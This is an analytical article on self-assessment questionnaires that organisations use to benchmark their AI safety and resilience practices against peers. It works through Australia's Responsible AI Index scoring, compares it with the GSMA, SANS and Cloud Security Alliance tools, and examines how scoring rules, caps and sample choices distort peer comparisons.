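# Self-assessment benchmarks for comparing an organisation's AI safety and resilience with its peers

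## What self-assessment benchmarks for AI safety are

A self-assessment benchmark is a questionnaire that an organisation answers about itself to get a score it can compare with those of others. Benchmarks for AI safety cover what an organisation does to stop its AI systems from causing harm, including whether it tests them before use, monitors them afterwards and knows what to do when they fail. Governments, industry bodies, training companies and consultancies offer them, usually online and free. In the simplest ones, the organisation's answers are the only evidence.

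Australia's Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool is a convenient example to follow in full. The research firm Fifth Quadrant built it, the government's National AI Centre sponsors it, and the practices and scoring rule behind it are public. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* explains that the tool is an online version of the Australian Responsible AI Index, a national survey.

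A transport company with 150 employees might run a customer chatbot and use AI to sort job applications. One person, the respondent, answers the self-assessment for the whole company. That person is more likely to run the technology or the business than to check on it. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), 20% of respondents were chief information or technology officers and 18% were general managers or directors, while only 5% headed AI governance, risk or ethics.

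Each item on the questionnaire is a practice, such as testing AI systems regularly or giving named people responsibility for them. The respondent states whether the company has implemented the practice, plans to, or neither. Fifth Quadrant sorts the Index's 45 practices into five groups, called dimensions, and scores each group together: Accountability and Oversight (13 practices), Safety and Resilience (11), Transparency (8), Fairness (7), and Explainability and Contestability (6).

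The company then gets a reading of its maturity, a benchmark against its industry and size group, and advice on what to improve next, according to *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, a page on the Australian government's business website. Its score out of 100 puts it in one of the Index's four maturity levels: Emerging (0 to 24), Developing (25 to 49), Implementing (50 to 69) or Leading (70 to 100).

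The organisations whose answers supply the figures for comparison make up the reference sample. For the published Index figures, these are the 418 organisations in the 2025 survey. A peer group is the part of the reference sample that resembles the participant. The transport company has two possible peer groups in the survey: 39 organisations in transport and utilities, with an average score of 38, and 97 organisations with 100 to 249 employees, with an average of 41. A score of 40 would put it slightly above the average for its industry and slightly below the average for organisations of its size.

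No outsider examines the chatbot or the recruitment system in this process. That would require an independent audit, in which an outside party gathers its own evidence, assesses the system against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Hiring a consultant to enter the staff's answers is not an independent audit.

### What "safety" and "resilience" cover

"Safety" and "resilience" here refer to the organisation's practices. The Index lists the practices closest to the everyday meaning of safety under the headings of risk management and of testing and monitoring. They include carrying out safety risk assessments, assessing how AI systems affect people, testing models for consistent performance, and monitoring outcomes for customers or employees.

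Resilience is more about what happens once a system is live and something goes wrong. Fifth Quadrant singles out three safeguards for this stage. The first is a process for detecting unintended consequences and model drift, the gradual worsening of a model as real conditions move away from the data it learned from. The second is oversight suited to systems that learn or act on their own. The third is recourse, a way for members of the public to get a remedy when an AI system harms them. Fifth Quadrant does not put all three in the dimension with "Resilience" in its name. It classes the oversight of autonomous systems as an accountability practice and lists recourse with contestability. A company that wants to know how it would cope with a failing AI system therefore has to read its answers practice by practice, because the dimension score alone could mislead it.

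Other benchmark owners set the scope differently. The Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, combines monitoring and incident response in one item under "Technical Controls". The item covers tracking risk indicators on deployed systems and having a plan to contain failures and recover from them (GSMA, 2024). *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), from the cybersecurity training company SANS Institute, includes questions on simulated attacks against AI systems and on whether the organisation could trace a harmful action by an AI agent back to the human who authorised it. But five of its fifteen questions concern using AI to defend the organisation's own networks. An organisation can therefore raise its SANS result by deploying good threat-detection software, even though that does little for job applicants whom its recruitment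 system treats badly.

The GSMA also has a set of tests that assess AI models rather than organisations. Its Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks evaluate models for capability, energy efficiency and safety, as TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) reported. An operator could choose a model that does well on such tests and still have no plan for what to do if it gives customers dangerous advice.

The emphasis on practices makes sense for the organisations that fill in these questionnaires. More than two-thirds of those in the Australian survey use AI systems from outside vendors. These organisations usually cannot retrain the model, but they can decide where to use it, check the vendor's claims, monitor the results and switch it off.

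### Who runs the tools, and which of them show peers

The Australian tool came out in August 2025. Fifth Quadrant (2025) presented it as a way for organisations to understand their capabilities, compare themselves with peers, and get advice in line with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, ten "guardrails" that the government had issued in September 2024. (In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the guardrails with six practices, called Guidance for AI Adoption.) Organisations can compare their scores with typical ones from the published survey behind the Index, and nearly 250 have completed the tool's assessment. The government sponsors the tool, but Fifth Quadrant also has a commercial interest in it. The firm sells research and advice on responsible AI, and it says on the Index's home page, Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2025*, that it will use visitors' contact details to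 write to them about its products and services.

The other clear case of peer comparison is the AI Company Data Initiative, run by a charity, the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Fowler (2026), the foundation's director of responsible business, describes it as a free and voluntary survey grounded in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. She says it is needed because data is lacking on how companies use AI, as opposed to how they develop it. According to Thomson Reuters, companies can map where they use AI and then compare themselves with others in their sector. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* puts the dataset at 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, which is much larger than the Australian sample. However, the dataset combines survey answers with companies' public disclosures. A company may monitor its AI systems without mentioning it in an annual report,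 so a participant that answers every question could look better than peers that have only disclosed less.

The GSMA tool gives an operator a maturity level but doesn't compare it with its peers. GSMA launched its roadmap in September 2024 to give telecoms operators a common approach, and announced that 19 operators had signed up by the launch. An operator first decides whether to assess the whole group, one national subsidiary or one function, and whether to use an internal or a third-party evaluator. People from legal, compliance, privacy and data teams then agree on a level, from Foundational to Advanced, for each of 20 items. The online version, *RAI Maturity Assessment Tool*, returns a summary and automatically generated recommendations.

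The GSMA's method has operators compare their result with "relevant industry averages", but neither the method document nor the tool supplies any. In an endorsement on GSMA's *Navigating the Path of Responsible AI*, a Deutsche Telekom board member praised the roadmap because it "creates comparability". It may do so for two operators who go through their levels together, though they would need to check that they had used the same version. GSMA's *Building trust in the Age of AI* reports that when European operators met in Oslo in November 2025, they found that no two of them applied AI governance in the same way and that each had modified its own maturity framework.

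SANS also gives only a level, not a comparison with peers. The participant answers 15 questions in about ten minutes and receives one of five stages, a breakdown of the score and some priorities. One question near the end is about the type of organisation, but the answer only changes how much weight each part of the questionnaire carries. SANS sells training, and the results page offers a conversation with a SANS adviser who can plan a "training path".

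SANS has a respectable argument for leaving peers out. When it released the underlying model in May 2026, it insisted that no single level is right for every organisation, because the target depends on how the organisation uses AI, its industry, its regulators and its tolerance for risk (SANS Institute, 2026). On this view, the average of other companies is the wrong target, because the whole industry may be neglecting something important, such as monitoring. In practice, though, a board that hears "Stage 2" doesn't know whether to worry, and a comparison gives it a starting point.

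The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, publishes results for individual organisations. Its public registry lists providers of cloud and AI services so that customers can look up a supplier before buying. Its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* has two levels for AI. At Level 1, the provider submits a questionnaire about itself, with optional automated grading. At Level 2, a third party provides the assurance. Readers can compare named providers by hand, which is more than SANS or the GSMA offers, but the registry does not give a participant an average or a rank. The Alliance also has a separate maturity model for an organisation's whole AI security programme, which it says sits on top of the detailed questionnaire.

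Some firms offer a free score as a way to meet customers. Kyndryl, an IT services company, invites visitors to *How resilient is your enterprise in an AI-native world?* to compare themselves with "industry benchmarks", but does not say whose results these are. The quiz covers cyber resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and outages, so it overlaps only partly with AI safety. The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, uses the same format in *Use Our 5-Minute AI Readiness Assessment to Find Your Starting Point*, which has the heading "Benchmark Your Responsible AI Maturity" and leads to a readiness score, followed by a starter toolkit, a one-to-one review or a strategy briefing. Such a quiz might still help start a conversation inside a company. But the word "benchmark" in a title doesn't show that a quiz compares participants with their peers, and a participant should find out how many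 organisations are in the reference sample, what kind they are and when they answered.

### Where the format came from

The Australian Index was first published in 2021 and again in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Catriona Wallace, a specialist in AI ethics, conceived it and developed it with Fifth Quadrant. According to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*, the first edition covered more than 400 organisations and already had a self-assessment tool. Fifth Quadrant therefore slightly overstates the novelty of the 2025 tool by calling it Australia's "first national resource of its kind". Press coverage on Gradient Institute's website gives the average score in 2021 as 62 out of 100, and the average in 2025 was 43. This difference is not evidence of decline, because Fifth Quadrant changed the Index in 2024 and tracks scores from year to year only from then on.

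Cybersecurity had self-assessment with peer comparison a decade earlier. In June 2009 the US Congress directed the Department of Homeland Security to find a way to measure gaps in the cybersecurity of state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The department ran the first Nationwide Cybersecurity Review in 2011. It ran the second in 2013 with several partners, including the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), through which these governments share information about threats. The review has been annual since then.

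MS-ISAC's *2018 Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2019) is a mature example of the format. Staff responsible for cybersecurity answered 108 questions, one for each item in a widely used federal framework, on a scale from 1 ("Not Performed") to 7 ("Optimized"). Individual results were confidential, but each participant could compare its own with the results of its peer group as a whole. MS-ISAC formed a peer group only where at least five organisations had taken part. A team of practitioners from state, local and tribal governments had also set a recommended minimum score of 5. In 2018 all three groups averaged below it, so a county could score well above its peers and still miss the minimum.

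The 2018 results also show that a peer average can move for reasons unrelated to anyone's security. New participants averaged 3.52 and returning ones 4.57, so an influx of newcomers pulled the average down, and MS-ISAC attributed a further drop of 1.5% to changes in the questions. Averages moved more in small groups. The tribal average fell by 12% in 2017 and rose by 48% in 2018, when the group had six members. These effects aren't specific to cybersecurity, so an AI benchmark with a small peer group is likely to show them too.

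Participation in the review grew from 669 organisations in 2018 to 4,151 in the 2024 round, 85% of them local bodies, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025). Grant money probably helped. Completing the review satisfies a requirement of the federal Homeland Security Grant Program, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR)*. Federal support for the review itself has since become less certain. The government was still paying part of its cost in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap*, but CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency, let the funding agreement end on 30 September that year. The review continued, and Tennessee told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that it ranked first in the country for completions in both 2024 and 2025.

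AI benchmarks have copied the format but lack some of the conditions that supported it. The review's questions are based on a framework that changes slowly and that its participants already use, whereas Australia replaced its ten guardrails about a year after issuing them. No grant depends on completing the Australian AI tool, so it relies on volunteers, and organisations with no AI safeguards have little reason to complete it.

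## From questions to a score

Before answering, a company chooses which AI systems to cover and which employees will respond, and both choices affect its score. A scoring rule then turns the answers into a number. Reasonable rules differ so much that a company with plans for every measure but none in place can get half marks under one and zero under another.

### What the assessment covers

The Australian tool requires one answer for the whole organisation, which is awkward for the transport company if it treats its chatbot and its recruitment system differently. Suppose the personnel team tests the recruitment system for bias every quarter, but nobody has tested the chatbot since its launch. "Implemented" is then true only of the recruitment system, and the published scoring rule has no provision for partial coverage. A cautious respondent would count a practice as implemented only if it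 covers every system that could seriously harm someone. The company should write down whichever convention it adopts, because next year's respondent may otherwise use a different one and the score would change for that reason alone.

Practices can differ widely within an organisation. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey about 35,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and again in 2015. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019) reports that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. The survey covered general management in factories, so the figure may not hold for AI. A company that buys all its AI through one department might be fairly uniform. But where personnel and customer service have each bought their own system, a single answer for the company could hide large differences between them.

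Narrowing the scope to a subsidiary or a function, as GSMA allows, makes the questions easier to answer accurately. But comparing a personnel department's score with the scores of whole companies is not very informative.

Other instruments assess a single system. Australian government agencies assess a proposed use of AI with a tool described in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) instead covers an organisation's entire AI security programme, and the Alliance contrasts it with models that focus on AI governance or on individual projects. A grid from the software security nonprofit OWASP falls between the two. According to Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), OWASP released the grid in June 2026, and it sets nine tiers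 of AI use against five levels of governance. A few of the 45 combinations carry the label "do not deploy" unless governance reaches level 3. An organisation places each of its systems on the grid and gets a list of mismatches.

The transport company can answer the Australian questions separately for the chatbot and the recruitment system, keep both sets of answers, and submit a combined set for the benchmark.

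To do any of this, an organisation needs to know what AI it has. GSMA's *Step-by-Step Guide* (2024) lists a register of AI uses among the four things an organisation should set up first. A spreadsheet with columns for each system's data, purpose, owner, costs and risks is enough. Cycode advises organisations to spend ninety days finding and measuring their AI use before they score anything. It sells software for that job, so it has an interest in the advice, but the problem is real. In Cycode's own survey of 400 organisations, all had AI-generated code in their products or systems, and only 19% claimed complete visibility of where and how they were using AI. Ninety days is surely too long for a company with two purchased systems, which could reasonably start by asking each head of department what their staff use.

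### Who answers

The simplest approach is to let one person answer everything. At the transport company this might be the chief information officer, who would know whether the company has a governance committee, a training course or legal advice on liability, because these are documented and usually involve senior staff. But the chief information officer may not know about more junior employees' daily work, such as whether recruiters ever overrule the system's ranking of applicants, whether anyone reads the chatbot's conversations, or which free AI tools employees use without permission. A customer service manager would know some of this but might never have heard of the committee. Any one person would have to answer "I don't know" for many of the 45 practices, and the published rule doesn't assign a points value to that answer, so the respondent has to guess or ask colleagues.

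Surveying senior staff doesn't solve this. In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and accepted only senior respondents with some visibility into decisions about responsible AI. That makes sense for questions about leadership and strategy. But the same people also reported on technical measures that an engineer would often know more about, such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are subjective and that surveys tend to draw more positive responses than other ways of collecting data.

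GSMA's meeting brings together legal, compliance, privacy and data staff because a group knows more than any of its members. But everyone may settle on whatever the most senior person thinks. Having each person answer separately before the meeting would reduce that risk and show where people disagree. If the chief information officer believes the company monitors its chatbot but the customer service manager has never seen it happen, discovering that disagreement is more useful to the company than its score.

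Questionnaire design can help too. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, built a question bank that links detailed questions about risk to broader ones, so that different parts of an assessment aren't done in isolation. An engineer could then answer the detailed question about drift, and a director could check that answer before stating that the company monitors its AI.

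A company that spends a week checking its answers may well look worse than peers that are no better, because the published Australian figures are based on quick answers. One respondent from each organisation completed a 15-minute online survey. Even if they had spent the whole time on the 45 practices, they would have had 20 seconds for each, and the survey also covered strategy, concerns and uses of AI.

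### One fact under different answer formats

Suppose the transport company's data team occasionally checks the live recruitment model for drift but keeps no records. This is better than nothing but well short of a proper process, and how much credit it earns depends on the questionnaire.

Under the Australian format, the respondent must choose "implemented", "planned" or "neither". Fifth Quadrant describes the practice as having "robust processes" to catch drift and other unexpected problems in live systems. A generous respondent counts the existing checks and chooses "implemented", which earns full credit. A strict one decides the checks aren't "robust" and chooses "planned" (half credit) if the company intends to improve them, or "neither" (no credit) if it doesn't. All three answers are defensible, but none describes what the team actually does.

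GSMA's format gives the evaluator less discretion. For each item, the evaluator reads the criteria for all four levels (Foundational, Evolving, Performing and Advanced) and may choose a level only if the operator meets every criterion for it and for the levels below. GSMA says an evaluator who is unsure between two levels should take the lower. Two items are relevant to the example. Model risk management, which GSMA's *Technical Controls* defines as covering model drift, requires clear written policies and procedures for the Evolving level. For monitoring and incident response, GSMA expects logs or a dashboard at the Advanced level. The team has no written procedure and no response plan, so it is Foundational on both.

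Foundational is also the lowest level, and GSMA does not allow blank answers. An operator that never checks for drift would therefore get the same result as this team. GSMA's strictness prevents the team from claiming too much, but it also gives the team no credit for its occasional checks.

Even detailed criteria can leave the right level unclear. *Technical Controls* requires a documented incident response plan for the Evolving level, while the *Step-by-Step Guide* tells operators only to start developing one at Evolving and to have it documented for Performing. An operator with a half-written plan could therefore justify either Foundational or Evolving. The instruction to choose the lower level makes the answer Foundational, provided the evaluator has seen both documents.

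The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 with written descriptions of the scores. On incident response, for example, an organisation scores 0 to 1 if it has no procedure for AI incidents, 2 if it applies its general incident process to AI, 3 if it has AI-specific procedures and structured logs, and 5 if it learns continuously after incidents. Respondents choose the description that fits, which is easier to do consistently than judging whether a process is "robust". However, scores of 0 and 1 share one description, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

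None of the 15 SANS questions is about model drift, so the team's checks hardly count. Even if the respondent counted them towards some answer, it could score no higher than 2, the limit for any capability without a document, policy or metric. The omission makes sense for a questionnaire aimed at security teams. Cochran (2026), in *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook*, separates security incidents, such as data theft, from safety and reliability incidents, such as harmful bias, and assigns the latter to legal and risk staff. A company that wants to know whether its recruitment model is getting worse will need another questionnaire.

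The survey by Reuel and colleagues comes closest to describing the team. The second of its five monitoring levels, worth 25 points out of 100, is general monitoring by technical staff without a specific plan for responsible AI. But for individual technical measures, Reuel and colleagues give 100 points if the company has fully put the measure into operation and 0 if it has done so only partly or not at all.

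So the same occasional checks can earn anything from zero to full marks. Written descriptions narrow the range but lengthen the questionnaire. Five descriptions for each of the 45 Australian practices would make 225, and few volunteers would read them all.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the scale. In the 2025 Australian survey, 58% of respondents rated their organisation at 8 or more out of 10 for human oversight of AI, while 23% had implemented specific oversight measures for autonomous or self-learning systems. Fifth Quadrant calls this difference of 35 percentage points a gap between confidence and implementation. However, respondents were rating whether people can step in when a system goes wrong. That is closer to another practice on the list, mechanisms for human intervention in AI decisions, which 37% had implemented. The gap is then 21 points, which is still large,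 but a good part of the headline figure comes from comparing two different things.

### The Australian formula

Fifth Quadrant gives 2 points for a practice the organisation has implemented, 1 for a practice it plans to implement, and 0 otherwise. It then rescales each of the five dimensions to a maximum of 20:

dimension score = 20 × points earned ÷ (2 × number of practices in the dimension)

The total is the sum of the five dimension scores.

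The transport company might have implemented 12 practices and be planning another 13. The table shows a distribution of these practices that gives the score of 40 from the earlier example.

| Dimension | Practices | Value of one implemented practice | Company has implemented | Company plans | Dimension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and Oversight | 13 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 | 10.00 |
| Safety and Resilience | 11 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 | 7.27 |
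| Transparency | 8 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 8.75 |
| Fairness | 7 | 2.9 | 1 | 3 | 7.14 |
| Explainability and Contestability | 6 | 3.3 | 1 | 2 | 6.67 |
| Total | 45 | | 12 | 13 | 39.83 |

For Safety and Resilience, the company earns 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8 points out of a possible 22, which scales to 20 × 8 ÷ 22 = 7.27. Its plans account for 14.8 of its 39.8 points overall. Without them, it would score 25, the bottom of the "Developing" level.

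Fifth Quadrant does not publish these worked figures or the ones that follow, but they can be derived from its rule. An organisation that plans every practice but has implemented none earns 1 point out of 2 on each, which gives it 10 out of 20 in every dimension and 50 in total. That score puts it at the "Implementing" level. Fifth Quadrant describes organisations at this level as "actively embedding responsible AI with solid frameworks", and on average they have implemented 18 or 19 practices.

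Few real organisations will be so extreme, but plans also add to ordinary scores. Among the organisations that completed the online tool, 20% had a process for detecting drift and 34% planned one. For every 100 organisations, working processes earned 40 points and plans earned 34, so nearly half the credit for detecting drift went to organisations that were not yet doing it.

Under the all-or-nothing rule that Reuel and colleagues apply to technical measures, the organisation with only plans would score 0 instead of 50. That is more accurate for a benchmark of safety, because a plan doesn't protect a job applicant this year. Plans are also easy to state, and the Australian tool's published rule requires no budget, owner or date. A tool meant to encourage improvement might still reasonably give credit for plans, since a company that has noticed a gap and intends to close it is in a better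 position than one that hasn't noticed. A company can apply the all-or-nothing rule to its own Australian answers by recalculating the total without plans.

The other consequence comes from the rescaling, which makes one explainability practice worth 3.3 points and one accountability practice worth 1.5, because the same 20 points are divided among 6 practices in one dimension and 13 in the other. A company with a score of 47 would reach the "Implementing" level by introducing one explainability practice, but would stay in "Developing" if it introduced an accountability practice instead. An organisation that has implemented all 24 practices in accountability and safety, and plans nothing else, scores 40, while one that has implemented all 21 practices in the other three dimensions scores 60.

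Fifth Quadrant rescales the scores so that each dimension has equal weight. If it simply added up the points, accountability would make up 29% of the total and explainability 13%, only because the questionnaire has more items on accountability. But neither the equal weights nor the weights within a dimension are based on how much harm each practice prevents. For example, monitoring industry standards, an accountability practice, counts as much as oversight designed for autonomous systems.

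Some practices don't apply to every company. One of the 45 is to assess vendors' claims about AI models bought from outside. A company that builds all its own models has no reason to do this, but it loses the points because the published rule always divides by the full number of practices. Reuel and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only about measures for risks that the respondent has called relevant, but then a company that overlooks a risk isn't marked down for it. They found that companies naming more risks had lower scores for technical measures, and suggested that greater risk makes the work harder. The scoring rule may also contribute, because a company that names few risks has fewer measures to put in place.

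### Averages and caps

The Australian total gives each dimension equal weight, so a high score in one can make up for a low score in another. An organisation that has implemented every practice except the 11 in Safety and Resilience, and plans none of those, would score 80 and be rated "Leading".

GSMA's overall result has the same weakness, despite the strict rule for each item, because it is the mean of the levels across all 20 items. If the levels count as 1 to 4, an operator that is Advanced on 19 items and Foundational on the other, monitoring and incident response, averages 3.85. An executive who saw only the overall level would not know that the operator couldn't deal with a failing system.

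SANS tries to prevent this with caps. It scores three groups of questions, called pillars: Protect (securing AI systems), Utilize (using AI for the organisation's own cyber defence) and Govern (policy, risk and oversight). It combines the scores in a weighted average, then caps the overall stage at no more than one above the Govern stage and no more than one above the lowest pillar.

An organisation might be at Stage 4 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern. Cochran's default weights are 35% for Protect, 30% for Utilize and 35% for Govern, so the average is 0.35 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.35 × 2 = 3.6. This rounds to Stage 4, which SANS calls "Managed/Integrated", but because Govern is at 2, the overall result can be no higher than Stage 3. Changing the weights would make little difference. SANS gives Govern 45% for education and research organisations, and the average would then be between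 3.1 and 3.65 however the other 55% was divided, so the result would still be Stage 3.

SANS presents these as two rules, but the governance rule is redundant. Govern is itself a pillar, so the lowest pillar can't score higher than Govern, and the cap based on the lowest pillar is always at least as strict. The governance rule reflects a belief that governance comes first, but a weak Utilize pillar limits the stage just as much. An organisation that scores 4 on Protect and Govern but 1 on Utilize has an average of 3.1 and a cap of 2. It secures and governs its AI well, but lands at Stage 2 because it makes little use of AI to catch hackers. SANS argues that a severe imbalance in any pillar is a vulnerability, but that is hard to accept for a company whose main concern is treating job applicants fairly.

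Caps can also miss the most important weakness, because they apply to pillars and not to single answers. If a pillar score is the mean of its five answers, an organisation that scores 0 on incident response and 4 on the other four Govern questions would have a Govern score of 3.2 and could still reach Stage 4.

Caps also increase the effect of mistakes. When Govern is the lowest pillar, a one-point error in its score shifts the cap by a full point, but the default average by only 0.35. If the only respondent is a security engineer who knows little about the company's policies, the least reliable answers may determine the result.

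Still, the idea behind caps suits safety better than averaging does. Good documentation doesn't detect drift, and a diligent committee does little for an applicant wrongly rejected by a model that nobody is monitoring. Averages are better for tracking progress, because every improvement shows up, and for comparing many organisations, because with only five stages many of them would get the same result. (The US Department of Defense scores its contractors' cybersecurity differently, subtracting points for each requirement they fail to meet.) It makes sense to use the average to follow change over time and the lowest dimension to decide what to look at first. The transport company's lowest is Explainability and Contestability, with 6.67 out of 20, or 33%. That is also in the "Developing" range, so a cap of one level above the weakest dimension wouldn't change its result. The same cap would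 move the organisation with 80 points and no safety practices from "Leading" to "Developing".

### Whether a higher score means safer AI

For a company that wants to avoid harm, a score is valid if organisations with higher scores run safer AI systems. The questionnaires' designers mostly cite expert opinion as support. GSMA had more than 20 experts review its roadmap and consulted operators on the design. Cochran reports that SANS tried out its model with practitioners in the field, and that a panel with contributors from Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance and other organisations reviewed it. Reuel and colleagues relied on earlier research and interviews with experts. Experts can spot a missing practice or a badly worded question, but their approval doesn't establish that a Stage 4 company has fewer failures than a Stage 2 company.

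Fifth Quadrant instead compares users of its online tool, who averaged 44, with the organisations in its survey, which averaged 43. It takes this as a sign that 44 fairly represents the national picture. But the two groups differed more than their averages suggest. Of the tool's users, 31% were "Emerging" and 21% "Leading", compared with 17% and 12% in the survey. Even a perfect match would only mean that the two groups had answered the same questions in the same way, including any that both had misunderstood.

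Stronger support would resemble the research on factories by Bloom and colleagues. They compared management practices with productivity, which doesn't depend on what managers think of their own methods, and found that the practices accounted for more than 20% of the variation in productivity. A similar test for AI would compare scores with the number of harmful failures, or with the time an organisation took to notice them. Counting failures would be tricky, because organisations that monitor their systems well will find more of them, and a company with no monitoring might report none. It would be fairer, but much more expensive, to plant a known fault in a test copy of each organisation's system and time how long its staff took to find it.

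Some of the differences between organisations may come from the scoring. Reuel and colleagues found that 9% of companies reached the top level for organisational measures such as policies and leadership, but only 0.8% did for technical measures, and none did for both. They conclude that companies are better at planning than at carrying plans out, which is plausible and fits the Australian finding that committees are more common than checks on live systems. However, Reuel and colleagues gave partial credit for organisational measures and none for unfinished technical ones, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

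Reuel and colleagues also criticise many earlier questionnaires for undefined terms and unclear scoring. The Australian tool's scoring is clearer because its rule is public.

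## The comparison with peers and what it reveals

The owner of a benchmark can recruit respondents for its reference sample, as Fifth Quadrant did for its survey, or build the sample from people who use its tool. The owner then decides which organisations count as peers and which figures to show. These choices can raise or lower a company's standing even when its practices stay the same.

### What the participant sees

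The transport company's score of 40 is close to the averages for its industry and for organisations of its size. Its level, "Developing", isn't very informative, because almost half the organisations surveyed are at that level.

A rank is more precise than a level, and it can be estimated from the share of organisations that Fifth Quadrant publishes for each level. In the survey, 17% scored below 25 and another 48% scored from 25 to 49. If scores are spread evenly within that second band, the company is ahead of about 46% of organisations. Because the band is so crowded, one more explainability practice, worth 3.3 points, would move the company past roughly 6% of the survey, compared with about 1% for a "Leading" company.

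Comparing scores by dimension shows where a company differs from others. The table sets the transport company's scores from the earlier example beside the averages of both Australian samples. Each dimension is scored out of 20.

| Dimension | Transport company | Survey (418) | Tool's users (nearly 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and Oversight | 10.0 | 7 | 9 or 10 |
| Safety and Resilience | 7.3 | 8 | 9 or 10 |
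| Transparency | 8.8 | 9 | 9 or 10 |
| Fairness | 7.1 | 9 | 7 |
| Explainability and Contestability | 6.7 | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Total | 39.8 | 43 | 44 |

The company looks strong on accountability and weak on fairness compared with the survey, but it is about average on both compared with the tool's users. Explainability is a weakness in both comparisons, although the company is 3.3 points below the survey average, which is the number of points it would get for implementing one practice.

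Comparing practices one by one is more useful still, but a company can then overlook what its peers also neglect. The rarest practice in the survey was assessing vendors' claims, which 21% of organisations had done. Even at the "Leading" level, only half had. A transport company that bought its chatbot and recruitment system without checking the sellers' claims is therefore normal, and a list of the practices on which it trails its peers would not include this check. For a company that builds no AI itself, though, checking vendors' claims may be the most important of the 45 items.

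Other benchmark owners offer different comparisons. The US Nationwide Cybersecurity Review groups peers by both type of government and field of work, such as state health and human services (Center for Internet Security, *NCSR FAQs*, 2020). The Cloud Security Alliance has planned more detailed comparisons for its registry. In *Valid-AI-ted* (2025), its chief executive, Reavis, promised median and top-quartile scores for each area of security, maps of the controls that are most often weak, and comparisons by size or sector. The top-quartile scores would give a company that is already above average a target.

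### Two samples with nearly the same average

Fifth Quadrant takes reassurance from how close the two averages are, 44 for the tool's users and 43 for the survey, but the closeness is partly luck. With samples of these sizes, the one-point difference has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the two populations' true averages could be identical or about four points apart.

The two groups also reached similar totals in very different ways.

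| Practice implemented | Tool's users | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging business leadership on responsible AI | 53% | 28% |
| Monitoring industry standards | 47% | 32% |
| Reviewing global best practice | 46% | 27% |
| AI risk or governance committee | 45% | 33% |
| Processes to catch drift and unintended consequences | 20% | 33% |
| Recourse for members of the public | 21% | 30% |
| Oversight suited to autonomous or self-learning systems | 17% | 23% |

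(For drift, the survey figure is for the closest item in the published results, robust processes for ongoing monitoring and testing.)

The tool's users were well ahead of their peers on leadership and committees but behind on safeguards for live systems. Chance can't plausibly explain their 25-point lead in leadership engagement. The users' lead on accountability and their deficit on fairness largely cancel out in the total score.

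Fifth Quadrant concludes from the tool's results that organisations have made more progress on commitment than on control. In the survey, however, governance committees and monitoring were equally common, and fewer organisations had engaged their leaders than had set up monitoring. Fifth Quadrant also calls fairness the weakest area, but in the survey the weakest was accountability. Its warning that most organisations lack a safety net is better supported, because none of the three safeguards for live systems was in place at more than a third of organisations in either sample. Among the tool's users, the three shares add up to 58%, so at least 42% had none of the safeguards.

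Self-selection probably explains much of the difference between the samples. Fifth Quadrant encouraged attendees at an AI conference in Brisbane in October 2025 to try the tool, as its director Steve Nuttall recounts in *AI Leadership Summit 2025* (2025). People who go to such events are more likely than most to work where senior managers already talk about responsible AI, which fits the 53% for leadership engagement. It doesn't explain the many users at the "Emerging" level, but organisations that are just starting may also look for a free assessment, while those in the middle may see less need for one. A breakdown of the users by industry, size and experience with AI would help to test this explanation.

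The survey is the better basis for comparison because its respondents didn't come looking for a responsible AI assessment. Fifth Quadrant recruited them through a specialist online panel of business respondents between 2 April and 5 May 2025. It accepted only people with significant influence over AI strategy in organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. A firm with eight employees therefore has no peers in the survey. People who join survey panels may also differ from those who don't, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that.

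The answers also go out of date. A company that compares itself with the 2025 survey in December 2026 is using figures that are 19 months old. That may not matter much for the overall average, which fell by only one point between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, but the share of organisations at the "Leading" level rose by four points in the same year.

### How precise a peer average is

A construction company wants to know the average for its industry. The survey gives the exact average for the 28 construction companies it covered, but this is only an estimate of the industry average, and it is less precise the more scores vary.

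Fifth Quadrant's published results make it possible to put a lower limit on this variation. The survey had 70 organisations in "Emerging", 201 in "Developing", 97 in "Implementing" and 50 in "Leading", with average scores of 16, 37, 57 and 81. If every organisation had scored exactly the average for its level, the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the overall average of 43, would be:

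√[(70 × 27² + 201 × 6² + 97 × 14² + 50 × 38²) ÷ 418] ≈ 19

The calculation squares the distance between each level's average and 43. Scores also vary within levels, so the true figure must be somewhat higher.

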